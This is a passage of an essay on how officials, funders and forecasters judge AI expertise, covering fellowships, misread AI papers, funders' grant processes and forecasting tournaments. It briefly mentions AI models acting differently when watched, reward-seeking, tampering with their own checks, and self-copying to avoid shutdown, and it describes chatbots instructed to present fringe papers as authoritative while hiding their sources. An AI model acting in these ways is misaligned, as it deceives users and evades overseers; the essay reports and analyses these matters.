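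Horizon defends its fellowship, the Washington Examiner reports, by saying that it promotes no policy agenda and sets applicants no ideological test. By the paper's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon also says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. But Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so philanthropic and industry money are less separate than that suggests. Neither the party balance nor the source of the money shows what fellows have learned to take for granted.

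Both sides could be right about the same fellow. People who join a specialist community pick up its tacit sense of which results to doubt and whom to ignore, which a Senate office lacks and can't get from a report. They also pick up the community's sense of what is important. A newcomer among alignment researchers will learn to ask whether a model behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched. The newcomer will also notice that nobody at lunch talks about welfare algorithms, and may conclude that they are a minor problem. Someone who spent those years with lawyers for benefit claimants would learn the opposite priorities in the same way. Because nobody states these priorities as claims, newcomers have little occasion to question them.

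Fluency does not require agreement, however. Collins used his fluency to argue with Barish. A fellow may explain reward-seeking accurately and still think the fear of it overblown. A fellow's vocabulary therefore doesn't show that the fellow has adopted a community's views, as critics might infer, or that the fellow understands them, as supporters might. Spending time in a second community would help with the bias, because each group asks questions that the other has stopped asking.

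### A test for policy staff

An imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a pretender from a genuine member of a group, could replace some of this guesswork. *Groups and Individuals* (Evans, Collins and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the judge also belongs to that group and the genuine member answers as themselves, without trying to sound typical. Evans and colleagues expect a varied group to be easier to imitate, because more answers sound plausible. "AI researchers" are a very varied group, so a test of policy staff should use a narrower one, such as researchers who test large models for dangerous behaviour.

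To test the critics' complaint, the organisers would need two panels of judges, one of alignment researchers and one of machine learning researchers from outside that community. Each panel would compare the same policy staff's answers with genuine answers from a colleague in the panel's own group. Staff who passed with the alignment researchers but failed with the others would have learned one community's way of speaking.

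Judges usually ask six to eight questions. They should ask for reasons, since one-word answers reveal little, and work in teams of two or three. When Evans and colleagues ran 84 games about gender with students, pretenders did worse if teams had set the questions and written the genuine answers. Suitable questions for policy staff might include:

- A model stopped cheating on coding tests after more training. What would you check before telling a minister that the problem is solved?
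- Two laboratories tested the same model for the same danger and got opposite results. What would you suspect first, and why?
- Which well-known result from last year do you no longer rely on, and what changed your mind?
- Here is a technical argument, cut off where one side seems to have won. What should the other side reply?

As in Collins's first test, the organisers would exclude mathematics and edit out marks of style. The editing is especially important here because style can mislead judges. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people in Finland try to tell a human from ChatGPT 5.2 in written Finnish. Judgements based on language, often on whether an answer sounded colloquial, were wrong more often than right. AI researchers could make a similar mistake if they took jargon for understanding. The players would also have to be in a supervised room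 without a language model, or the organisers might end up testing the model.

Scoring uses the identification ratio, which is standard in this research:

identification ratio = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ (right + wrong + undecided)

A guess made with the lowest level of confidence counts as undecided. The ratio is 1 if judges always spot the pretender and about 0 if they are only guessing. The Finnish judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, so their ratio was 1 ÷ 36, or 0.03. Here are some invented results for 40 policy staff, each of whom plays once before each panel:

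| Judges | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 16 | 14 | 10 | 2 ÷ 40 | 0.05 |
| Other machine learning researchers | 27 | 7 | 6 | 20 ÷ 40 | 0.50 |

The staff would have passed easily with the first panel and mostly failed with the second, as the critics would predict. With only 40 games, chance could move either ratio up or down by about a quarter, so a smaller gap would mean little. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016) explains that an early aim of Collins's research programme was to find a sample size that gives stable ratios.

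A ratio near zero can also mean that the judges were poor, as Segersven and Henttonen point out. The organisers should therefore include some pretenders who have only read a popular book about AI. If the judges can't spot them either, the questions are too easy. A weak answer from the genuine researcher would also make the pretender beside them look better. Arsal, Suss and colleagues avoided this in *The Modified Imitation Game* (2021), a study of blind and sighted people, by setting everyone the same question and showing judges one answer at a time. Their scoring measures how well a judge can distinguish the two kinds of answer, separately from any tendency to suspect everybody. A programme that wanted to compare its fellows from year to year would benefit from using some fixed questions like these.

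Most imitation games compare groups, so this one would test a fellowship better than it would test any particular fellow. Horizon or TechCongress could run it with each cohort in the first month and the last, using new questions of similar difficulty. If the judges found the fellows harder to spot at the end, the fellows would have learned about AI while working in government; if easier, they would have been losing touch with the research that got them the job.

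## What goes wrong when AI papers are read without contact with researchers

Few officials or reporters will ever spend years among AI researchers, but nearly all of them can read AI papers, most of which are free online. Collins and Evans call what they gain this way primary source knowledge, which falls short of expertise. It can leave readers worse off than ignorance would, because they may feel able to decide alone when they would otherwise have asked an expert. For example, a minister who has read forty papers about a drug may not consult a doctor, and so may not learn that doctors stopped believing half of those papers years ago.

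### The paper that physicists ignored

Joseph Weber founded the search for gravitational waves, but by about 1975 most specialists had stopped believing his claims. Collins (1999), in *Tantalus and the Aliens*, explains that leading physicists still attacked his papers in prestigious journals between about 1985 and 1995, partly because they feared that members of Congress would get the wrong impression while LIGO needed money. Weber's 1996 paper would have deserved a Nobel Prize if it had been right, but most specialists already disbelieved him, so they neither read it nor wrote a rebuttal. An outsider who looked for criticism of it would have found none, and might have concluded that it had held up.

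The screening program that passed Weber's paper in 2015 otherwise works well. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) reports that over one year it flagged 88 per cent of the physics papers that human moderators went on to reject. But it also passed a 1978 acoustics paper that had once misled Reyes-Galindo, a trained physicist. His team had cited the paper because it came from a leading journal and was widely cited. A referee told them to find a better reference, because the paper dealt with a "silly polemic" of the 1970s. Citation counts are no more reliable. By 2015 Weber's paper had eight citations, three of them from Collins, while Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper on the MMR vaccine had 2,142.

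A case in Collins's *Rejecting Knowledge Claims* shows how specialists decide which papers to skip. In late 2010 a university physicist, whom Collins calls John Clapham, sent him a published paper arguing that LIGO could never work. Collins forwarded it to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists. Ten replied, and none intended to study it further. One already had about 800 unread papers in a folder. Most had never heard of the author or the journal. Several noticed that Clapham mainly cited his own work and a few obscure journals, and others said that attacks on relativity had gone stale long ago.

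Collins had never heard of the author or the journal either, but he could conclude nothing from this because he didn't know which names a physicist ought to recognise. A very experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw no obvious warning signs.

### Mbeki and AZT

Thabo Mbeki relied on papers in the same way as president of South Africa. In October 1999 South Africans were demanding that the government give the antiretroviral drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV, to stop them passing the virus to their babies. Mbeki told the second chamber of parliament that, according to a large volume of scientific literature, the drug was a danger to health, and he urged members to look it up on the internet. He later described ploughing through papers with dictionaries all around him and phoning the health minister to ask what words meant (quoted in Weinel 2009, *Thabo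 Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies*).

The papers were real, some of the dissenting scientists were eminent, and vocabulary was not the problem. According to a 2017 case study from the science-advice network INGSA, the best-known person to doubt that HIV causes AIDS was Peter Duesberg, a Berkeley professor with a distinguished record in research on viruses and cancer. Checking his credentials would only have made him look more reliable. There had also been a real dispute about long-term treatment with AZT, but Collins notes that by the end of the 1990s mainstream specialists hardly disagreed about a short course for pregnant women. Anyone who read all the papers together would have seen one large controversy.

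In May 2000 Mbeki set up an advisory panel of 33 people. About 16 were dissidents, and a leading South African scientist told Weinel that these were roughly all the dissidents there were. The other half of the panel represented everyone else in the field. Researchers later estimated that the delay led to about 35,000 babies being born with HIV between 2000 and 2005. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* cites an estimate that more than 330,000 lives were lost because of the wider failure to provide antiretroviral drugs in those years.

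Mbeki may not have been misled by reading alone. Weinel thinks it makes no difference whether he found the papers himself or got them from people such as Anthony Brink, a campaigner against AZT. But it affects the lesson, because if campaigners chose the papers, Mbeki had plenty of contact with people who followed the subject, but they were the wrong people. Advice to talk to a scientist would not have protected him, since Duesberg was one. Mbeki may also have had political reasons for refusing AZT, such as its cost, and found the papers convenient.

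### Three AI results and their readers

Misreadings of AI papers have not had consequences like these, but some have reached a very large audience. In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer. They gave the models puzzles and used a simulator to check every move. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Many commentators took this as proof that such models cannot reason.

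A careful reader could have used a little mathematics to find two weaknesses in the tests. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to write out every move, so the largest puzzles needed longer answers than the models could produce. Some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, but the researchers still counted the models' answers as failures.

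A newcomer could not learn from the paper alone how much weight to give it. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, supplied some of the history in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. For years, researchers had published supposed limits of language models, and others had argued that these limits mattered little in practice. Many of the faults reported in earlier papers had faded as models grew. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Chan also asked why anyone should judge a model without the tools that ordinary chatbots have, such as one for running code. With that tool, a model can solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a short program.

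The most popular reply to Apple's paper was a spoof. Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) with Anthropic's Claude Opus and listed the model as first author. It looked like any other technical comment, and people who wanted Apple to be wrong shared it as a refutation. It made some sound points, including the one about the impossible puzzle, but it also contained mathematical errors. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models who was defending Apple's result, pointed these out in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

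The first version said that the Tower of Hanoi tests "systematically exceed" the models' output limits at the points where the models failed. The later version, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), said only that the tests risk exceeding those limits. The difference matters because Apple's researchers had reported that models cut their reasoning short while well under the limit, so some of the failures were probably real. By then another paper, whose abstract appears in Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025), had called the spoof "a compelling critique". That paper's title added a third "Illusion", so it may have been partly a joke too.

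Lawsen had assumed that experts would see through the spoof, but he recalls a researcher telling him that real conference submissions are often about as good (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Weber's physics paper looked sound because a competent scientist had written it, whereas a fluent language model can now make a joke AI paper look as sound in an afternoon.

Model collapse is a clearer case of insiders knowing something that a paper's readers did not. In July 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that they had trained a small language model on text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Commentators warned that AI-written text would fill the internet and ruin future models.

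The damage was worst when each generation of models learned only from the previous one's output. The decline was much milder when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text, and developers have no reason to throw their old data away. Three months before the Nature paper appeared, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues had posted experiments in which models did not collapse if each generation's output was added to the original data instead of replacing it. Specialists had been discussing the problem since Shumailov's first preprint in 2023 and knew of this reply, but someone who first read about the problem in Nature probably did not. A reader who saw only the reply would have become too confident that collapse could be avoided, because other researchers soon argued that even a small share of machine-written text could stop a model improving as its data grew. In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and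 colleagues counted eight definitions of "model collapse" in the literature, some of which conflict.

The misreading of METR's time horizons was simpler. In March 2025 METR estimated that a leading model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person about 50 minutes, and that this figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The 50 minutes is how long a person takes, and most of the tasks were software problems that a computer could mark. At an 80% success rate, the figure was only about a fifth as long. Many people wrongly took the estimate to mean that the model could work alone for 50 minutes, or do any job that takes a person that long. METR has corrected the mistake in public, but readers could have avoided it without a contact at METR by reading past the graph.

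### How far public talk can take a reader

Outsiders can learn about researchers' doubts more easily in AI than in physics. Physicists mostly expressed their doubts about Weber's later work in meetings and corridors, where Collins heard them. Chan posted his doubts about Apple's paper on the Alignment Forum, which anyone can read, and Lawsen admitted to the joke in a newsletter. A congressional aide who waited a few weeks and read these posts would have had a fair idea of what researchers thought without meeting any.

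Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, count emails between scientists as a continuation of conversation if the scientists already know one another from meeting face to face. Public posts are blunter than journal articles, but they don't quite count as conversation, because the people writing them know that rivals and reporters are reading. Newcomers who read them must also still decide whom to believe. Marcus and Chan, for example, both wrote in public about the same paper and disagreed about how much it mattered. Since the Alignment Forum is mainly for alignment researchers, an aide who read only that would have picked up one community's opinion. And people seldom post about papers they are ignoring, so even in a very open field there might be no public sign that an AI paper has Weber's problem.

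An experiment could measure how much the posts help outsiders tell which papers specialists take seriously. For example, specialists in interpretability could pick twenty recent papers, ten they take seriously and ten they don't. One group of outsiders would sort the papers after reading only the papers themselves, and another would do so after also following the public discussion for a month. If the second group did nearly as well as other specialists, officials would have less need for the long immersion that Collins went through.

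The specialists' own list could be wrong. Vogt (2015), reviewing Collins's book *Are We All Scientific Experts Now?*, compares Weber with Raymond Davis, who detected far fewer neutrinos from the sun than theory predicted. Other physicists challenged the result for decades, and in 2002 Davis won a Nobel Prize. But he kept his credibility throughout, so insiders in this case doubted a correct result but did not ignore it.

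Neural networks are a more embarrassing example from AI. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) recalls that Marvin Minsky and other champions of hand-written programs persuaded the field that neural networks were a dead end. A visitor who spent the 1970s in the best AI laboratories and picked up their sense of what was worth reading would have learned to skip the research that led to today's models.

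Collins and his co-authors accept that a consensus can be mistaken, but regard it as the best technical advice available when a government has to decide. One of the physicists who declined to read Clapham volunteered that he knew about "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein". Relying on consensus seems right for deciding whether to keep building LIGO, since no funder could stop every time someone published a paper arguing that a detector won't work. It is harder to defend for warnings about AI, because the harm from ignoring a sound warning could far outweigh the effort of reading it, though there are also far more warnings than anyone could check.

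### Asking a chatbot instead

Many people now ask a chatbot to explain research instead of reading it themselves. This works well on settled questions. When Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models in April 2025 whether vaccines cause autism, every answer was no. Mbeki might have been better informed if he had used a 2025 chatbot instead of the internet in 1999.

The answers depend on what somebody has put into the chatbot, however. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, set up two customised versions of ChatGPT 5.1. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive for physics outside the mainstream. One set concerned gravitational waves. The other concerned the fine structure constant, a number that measures the strength of electromagnetism and that no accepted theory can predict. They told the chatbots to treat the papers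 as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that led back to viXra. Two physicists on the team then marked the answers out of ten, along with those of ordinary ChatGPT 5.1. Across both subjects the customised chatbots scored between 0 and 2, and the ordinary one between 6 and 10. These are the two physicists' marks for gravitational waves:

| Question | Ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 | Given ten fringe papers |
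|---|---|---|
| Do gravitational waves exist? | 7 and 9 | 1 and 0 |
| What are they? | 7 and 9 | 0.5 and 2 |
| Can they be detected? | 8 and 9 | 1 and 2 |
| Have they been detected? | 7 and 6 | 2 and 1 |
| Has LIGO detected them? | 8 and 7 | 2 and 2 |
| Are there other ways to detect them? | 8 and 10 | 2 and 1 |

The physicists had helped to choose the fringe papers, so they would have recognised the ideas when they marked the answers. The chatbots were also only following their instructions, so the result is no evidence that a chatbot will drift towards fringe science by itself. But it does show that someone can build a misleading chatbot with about ten hours' work choosing the papers on each subject and a few more hours writing the instructions. The answers were fluent, and team members who weren't physicists could not have told that they were wrong. A lobby group on either side of the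 AI debate could offer congressional staff a free briefing assistant built on ten papers of its choice, and the staff would have no easy way to tell that it was misleading them.

Collins thinks that even an honestly built chatbot lacks the upbringing that teaches scientists whom to trust. People learn this in a family, then at school, then in a trade, while a language model learns from text and its developers correct it afterwards. Collins and Thorne add that new science starts as talk within small groups, most of it never written down, so models should be weakest at the frontier of research. For example, Collins and colleagues asked several models to write a physics journal article about a supposed LIGO detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two of the models flagged that neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none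 flagged that LIGO could not have detected a system that heavy.

Collins and Thorne's other evidence is a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which holds a car, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. A contestant who wants the car does better to switch to the remaining box. In the new version, the contestants are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. All ten people whose answers the researchers kept did consider it. But the researchers had discarded four other replies, two of them because they gave no explanation, and switching is the right answer to the puzzle as most people would set it. The researchers also predict that models will get the new version right once people have discussed their paper online. A later success would therefore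 fit equally well with their theory and with the theory that models had become better at reasoning.

From this they conclude that models seem to get cleverer only because people keep writing more down. They allow that changes in design and training also help, but say models match PhD students at searching the literature and not at original thought. The claim about original thought has held up poorly. Christiano believes that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than people had made in the previous decade. A model cannot learn a new theorem from human writing, because no human has proved it.

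Collins and Thorne have a partial defence, because they accept that machines can contribute to "hypernormal" science, where everybody agrees on the rules and progress means solving set puzzles. Mathematics comes close to this when a computer can check each step of a proof. But Collins and Thorne also say that such work needs only time and resources, not creativity, which describes checking a proof better than finding one. Models also help with research that depends on experiments, since METR tentatively credited AI assistance with most of the speed-up at Anthropic. But the researchers there could judge what to trust, an ability Collins says models lack.

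A chatbot's ability to prove theorems is no evidence that it knows which papers specialists ignore. It might well report that physicists ignored Weber's 1996 paper, but only because Collins has written about it so often. A fair test would need papers that specialists ignore and that nobody has discussed in print. Chatbots could sort the same twenty interpretability papers as the outsiders, as long as the specialists kept their list offline until everyone had finished.

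## Whether skill at judging experts carries over to AI: funders and forecasters

Few AI safety funders or well-known forecasters built their reputations in AI. The largest donors got rich from software companies, some of their senior staff came from evaluating charities, and the best-known forecasters earned their track records predicting elections, wars and prices. They can claim to have learned in other fields how to tell good judgement from bad and to be applying that skill to AI, though they can hardly claim to know AI better than AI researchers do.

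### Running a science from outside

Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, asked how directors of large new science projects make technical decisions in fields where they have never done research, and how they get the researchers in those fields to accept the decisions. Gary Sanders was writing partly about himself. According to a Caltech oral history (2010), he trained in high-energy physics, became project manager of the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, and then managed the Thirty Meter Telescope. The study draws on interviews with two directors, so it is better evidence of how managers think they do the job than of how well they do it.

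Collins and Sanders concluded that the directors relied on both interactional expertise in the new field and referred expertise from the old one. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) distinguishes referred experts, who learn a trade at home before they travel, from ambassadors, who travel to learn one.

Barry Barish's experience at LIGO, which he took over in 1994, suggests that knowledge of how large collaborations go wrong carries over to a new project, as does a sense of which difficulties are routine. He told CERN Courier (2020) that he found people "going after each other" and began by moving out those who would not contribute constructively in the longer term. Then he and Sanders, who had worked together on a detector for a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled, turned to the technical and management weaknesses. In the argument with Collins about noise, Barish separated fundamental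 noise, which could have made the design unworkable, from "technical noise", which he called boring and hard work. He bet that engineers could deal with technical noise, and LIGO reached its design sensitivity in 2005.

Knowledge of the detector did not carry over. Collins had taken his objections from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, and Barish could answer them only because he had spent years learning the physics. Experience running LIGO was also little help with opponents outside science. In 2015 and again in 2019, Native Hawaiian protesters stopped construction of Sanders's telescope on Mauna Kea, a mountain they consider sacred.

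Physics World's reviewer complained in 2008 that Collins and Evans had left referred expertise undeveloped, and thought the concept undermined their claim that scientists have little authority outside their own specialism. If doing one science teaches general lessons about science, a scientist should have some authority in other sciences too. The careers of Barish and Sanders support this, but they moved from one kind of physics with huge machines to another. Moving from a software company or a charity evaluator to AI alignment is a much bigger change. Barish and Sanders also found out whether they had been right, because a detector either reaches its target sensitivity or doesn't, while a funder of AI safety may never find out.

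### How the grants are chosen

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who had worked at a hedge fund and helped start the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out its approach to grantmaking in a 2016 essay, *Hits-based Giving*. He argued that, as in venture capital, a few enormous successes can justify many failures, so the organisation would not insist on strong evidence or a high chance of success. It wanted to know what experts thought but would not defer to them, and it would not go to great lengths to avoid intellectual bubbles.

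Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then the main centre for alignment theory, are a good example because it published its reasons. In 2016 it asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to assess the institute's papers. It tentatively concluded that the institute had made limited progress and that other research had more potential, and it gave $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million it had been considering. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years. A major reason for the change was that a machine learning researcher, whom at least one of its close advisers considered outstanding, had reviewed a new paper very positively. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

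That decision depended heavily on the reviewer's standing, which the funder judged partly on another expert's word. The funder was borrowing the kind of social knowledge physicists used when they ignored Weber. The institute's technical research ended in 2024, which makes the sceptics of 2016 look right, but one failure tells us little about the funder's judgement because a funder that backs long shots expects most of them to fail.

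By 2025 Open Philanthropy had more research experience on its own staff. That February it announced plans to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research in 21 areas, and asked applicants to start with a 300-word expression of interest. Two of the staff who launched the call for proposals, Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau, had published in the field. Mendel had worked on the theory of how neural networks compute, and Nadeau on detecting when a model tampers with the measurements used to check it.

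The Survival and Flourishing Fund works differently. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and was an early investor in Anthropic. For each round, the fund appoints a panel of "recommenders", who read the applications and discuss them. Each recommender estimates how much good successive amounts of money would do at each organisation, and software then simulates how that person would spend a budget. Here are one recommender's estimates for two invented applicants:

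| | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab X | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Lab Y | 8 | 7 | 5 |

With $300,000 to spend, this recommender would give $100,000 to Lab X and $200,000 to Lab Y, because the three most valuable slices are worth 10, 8 and 7. If another recommender had already given Lab X $100,000, the next slice there would be worth only 4, so this recommender would give all $300,000 to Lab Y. The panel doesn't have to agree, because one enthusiastic recommender can fund an applicant whom nobody else likes.

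The donors follow the discussions, state how much they want to defer to each recommender, and can adjust the final amounts. Tallinn therefore has to rank the recommenders but not the research projects, which makes this an unusually pure case of judging experts. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who was a recommender in 2021, wrote afterwards that there were far more applications than anyone had time to study properly.

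### Donors and grant-makers

The 2015 revision of the classification puts funders and philanthropists under "resourcing", in the political phase, next to enthusiasts and amateur data collectors. Collins and colleagues say that such people can change the direction of research or help it succeed, but supplying the money gives them no standing on what is true. This seems right for donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Tallinn may decide that AI deserves their money more than malaria does, but the size of a donation is not evidence of whether a model will seek reward.

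Collins and Evans say that nobody could assess grant applications without interactional expertise. Deciding which of two interpretability projects is more likely to work is a technical judgement, whoever funds the projects. A single organisation can therefore act in the political phase when it chooses a cause and in the technical phase when it compares proposals. Its authority in the technical phase depends on what its staff and reviewers know.

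Some funders know the field well. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's technical safety grant-making before joining METR, had earlier written some of the theory of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues later tested. Mendel and Nadeau have contributory expertise in their own specialties. In most other areas they fund, they have to rely on fluency in the field's language, which they have ample opportunity to acquire because their job involves talking to researchers.

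But those researchers want funding from the grant-makers. The physicists had little to gain by flattering Collins, so he heard their doubts about one another's work and their own. An applicant has good reason to tell a grant-maker only why the project will succeed. A grant-maker may therefore learn less from a year of such conversations than from a year of talking with researchers in a laboratory canteen. Confidential references help, because researchers are franker about other people's projects.

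Referred discrimination should be most useful here. Someone who has assessed hundreds of charities may have learned how much to discount their directors' promises, as managers of science projects learn to do with scientists. However, GiveWell could check its impressions against randomised trials of bed nets and deworming pills, while no trial has shown which alignment project reduced the chance of an AI takeover.

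There is some published evidence on how well grant-makers predict. Open Philanthropy's staff often attach probabilities to statements about a grant, such as whether the recipient will hire a certain number of people by a certain date. In 2022 Javier Prieto, who worked there, published an analysis of more than 700 that they could by then score. It used the Brier score, the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

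where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The staff scored about 0.22. They were fairly well calibrated, which means that events they called 70 per cent likely happened roughly 70 per cent of the time. So they had a good idea of how uncertain they were, but they were only slightly better than a coin at telling which things would happen. The predictions also came from all the organisation's programmes, including ones with no connection to AI, and a grantee can meet every milestone without making AI any safer.

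Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, reviewed grants made in 2018 and 2019 by the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder of similar work. He judged that about half had gone as well as expected or better, and he found too little information to assess about a quarter of them. This is a respectable result, but he judged the grants against his own expectations and had no rejected applicants to compare them with.

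On this evidence, the donors mostly supply money and choose delegates, while the grant-makers have real but uneven interactional expertise. Skill gained on other causes may make the grant-makers better at judging AI research, but nobody has shown that it does. The staff who seem best qualified are those who have worked in the field.

### When a grant makes an expert

People become experts by spending time among experts, and grants pay for much of that time in AI safety because the field has few ordinary jobs. Open Philanthropy has supported the MATS training program for alignment researchers, research groups such as Redwood Research, and fellowships that place policy staff in Washington. After several years, the people it chose will be experts by any test Collins and Evans would accept, and some of them will review the next applicants.

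A funder's grants can skew the advice it receives even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a funder asks leading researchers whether it has neglected an important danger. Many of them may be leading researchers because the funder paid them to study other dangers, and they may honestly say that its priorities look sound. Collins and colleagues call funding "normal politics", and they also hold that every citizen may take part in deciding which problems deserve attention. When a handful of donors pay for most of a field, those donors have far more influence over that decision than any other citizen.

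A funder has underestimated AI before. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill to assess research on artificial intelligence. He was an eminent applied mathematician who worked on fluid flow and had no background in AI. In his report, published the next year, he concluded that the field had fallen far short of its promises, partly because the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively as problems get bigger, which was a serious difficulty for the programs of the time. Support for AI then shrank at most British universities. This left fewer people who could have found a way round the difficulty, so the report may have helped to make its pessimistic verdict come true.

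Several funders with different tastes would reduce this risk, as would a funder's willingness to pay for research that might embarrass it. Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for helping to fund the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the best-known comparison of people who worry about AI with skilled forecasters, in which the forecasters thought the danger was much smaller.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

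Superforecasters are people who came near the top of forecasting contests organised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. In these contests, they predicted events such as elections and border clashes, usually no more than about a year ahead. From June to October 2022, the institute where Tetlock works brought 89 of them together with 80 specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate and general existential risk. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read summaries of another team's arguments and could revise their answers again. They could win money for persuasive reasoning and for accuracy, including accuracy in predicting other people's answers to questions that would not resolve for decades.

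80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that the specialists in AI put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Both groups thought there was a chance of around 90 per cent that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards.

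The tournament's specialists were not a random sample of AI researchers. About four in ten had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with about one in ten superforecasters, and people who already worried about extinction had more reason to sign up. The gap may reflect which specialists volunteered as much as the views of specialists in general.

The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for the source of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. According to 80,000 Hours, the sceptics tended to expect gradual change and thought the world more resilient, while the worried participants expected more abrupt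 shifts. Even the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within 1,000 years, so part of the disagreement was about timing.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. The best one they found was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, in expectation, close only about 5 per cent of the gap. If that is right, even an excellent record on near-term questions would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

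### What happened to the near-term forecasts

In 2025 the institute scored the 2022 tournament's forecasts on questions that had resolved. Both the superforecasters and the specialists had badly underestimated AI. For example, they forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030, but it happened in July 2025.

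| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average chance given to the actual results on four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result favoured the specialists' forecast over the superforecasters' by nearly four to one (8.6 to 2.3). The other benchmarks pointed the same way, but the same burst of progress drove all the results, so they provide much less evidence than four independent tests would.

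The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly across all the resolved questions. For example, both were too optimistic about some technologies for dealing with climate change. The best near-term forecasters did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-range risk. These results make it hard to settle the argument by comparing track records so far.

The results still weaken one defence that supporters of the superforecasters could give in 2022, that a general skill at weighing evidence was worth more than knowledge of AI. On the questions about AI, that skill didn't make up for the missing knowledge. The superforecasters were surprised by a change that was already under way. If they expect AI to develop gradually partly because they underestimated its speed, the same mistake affects their extinction estimate. It is unclear by how much, since a person can expect fast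 progress and still think people will keep control.

### People and machines on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, has also been comparing people with AI systems, which caught up in 2026. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both and had never been won by an AI. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

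The points compare the logarithms of the probabilities that the two sides gave to what actually happened. A lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the right answer a probability about a fifth higher than the other side did, while a lead of 0.26 means the two probabilities were almost exactly the same.

These results bear on whether a good forecaster has to belong to a community of experts. Robert Evans found that economic forecasters do. His study, summarised in Cardiff University's *Publications*, argues that contact with academics, policymakers and business people gives their forecasts meaning and helps fine-tune them. Some of these contacts join private clubs where forecasters and clients trade knowledge. A bot has no such contacts, but it can match professionals on Metaculus by working from written information, at least on questions that resolve within months. Judging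 whether an unpublished alignment result is sound may be different, because much of what specialists know about it has never been written down.

For the same reason, the bots' success doesn't establish that they can judge the risk of extinction. But a bot can make thousands of forecasts a year, while a person can make only a few hundred careful ones, so researchers could find the limits of a bot's skill much sooner.

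### From next year to 2100

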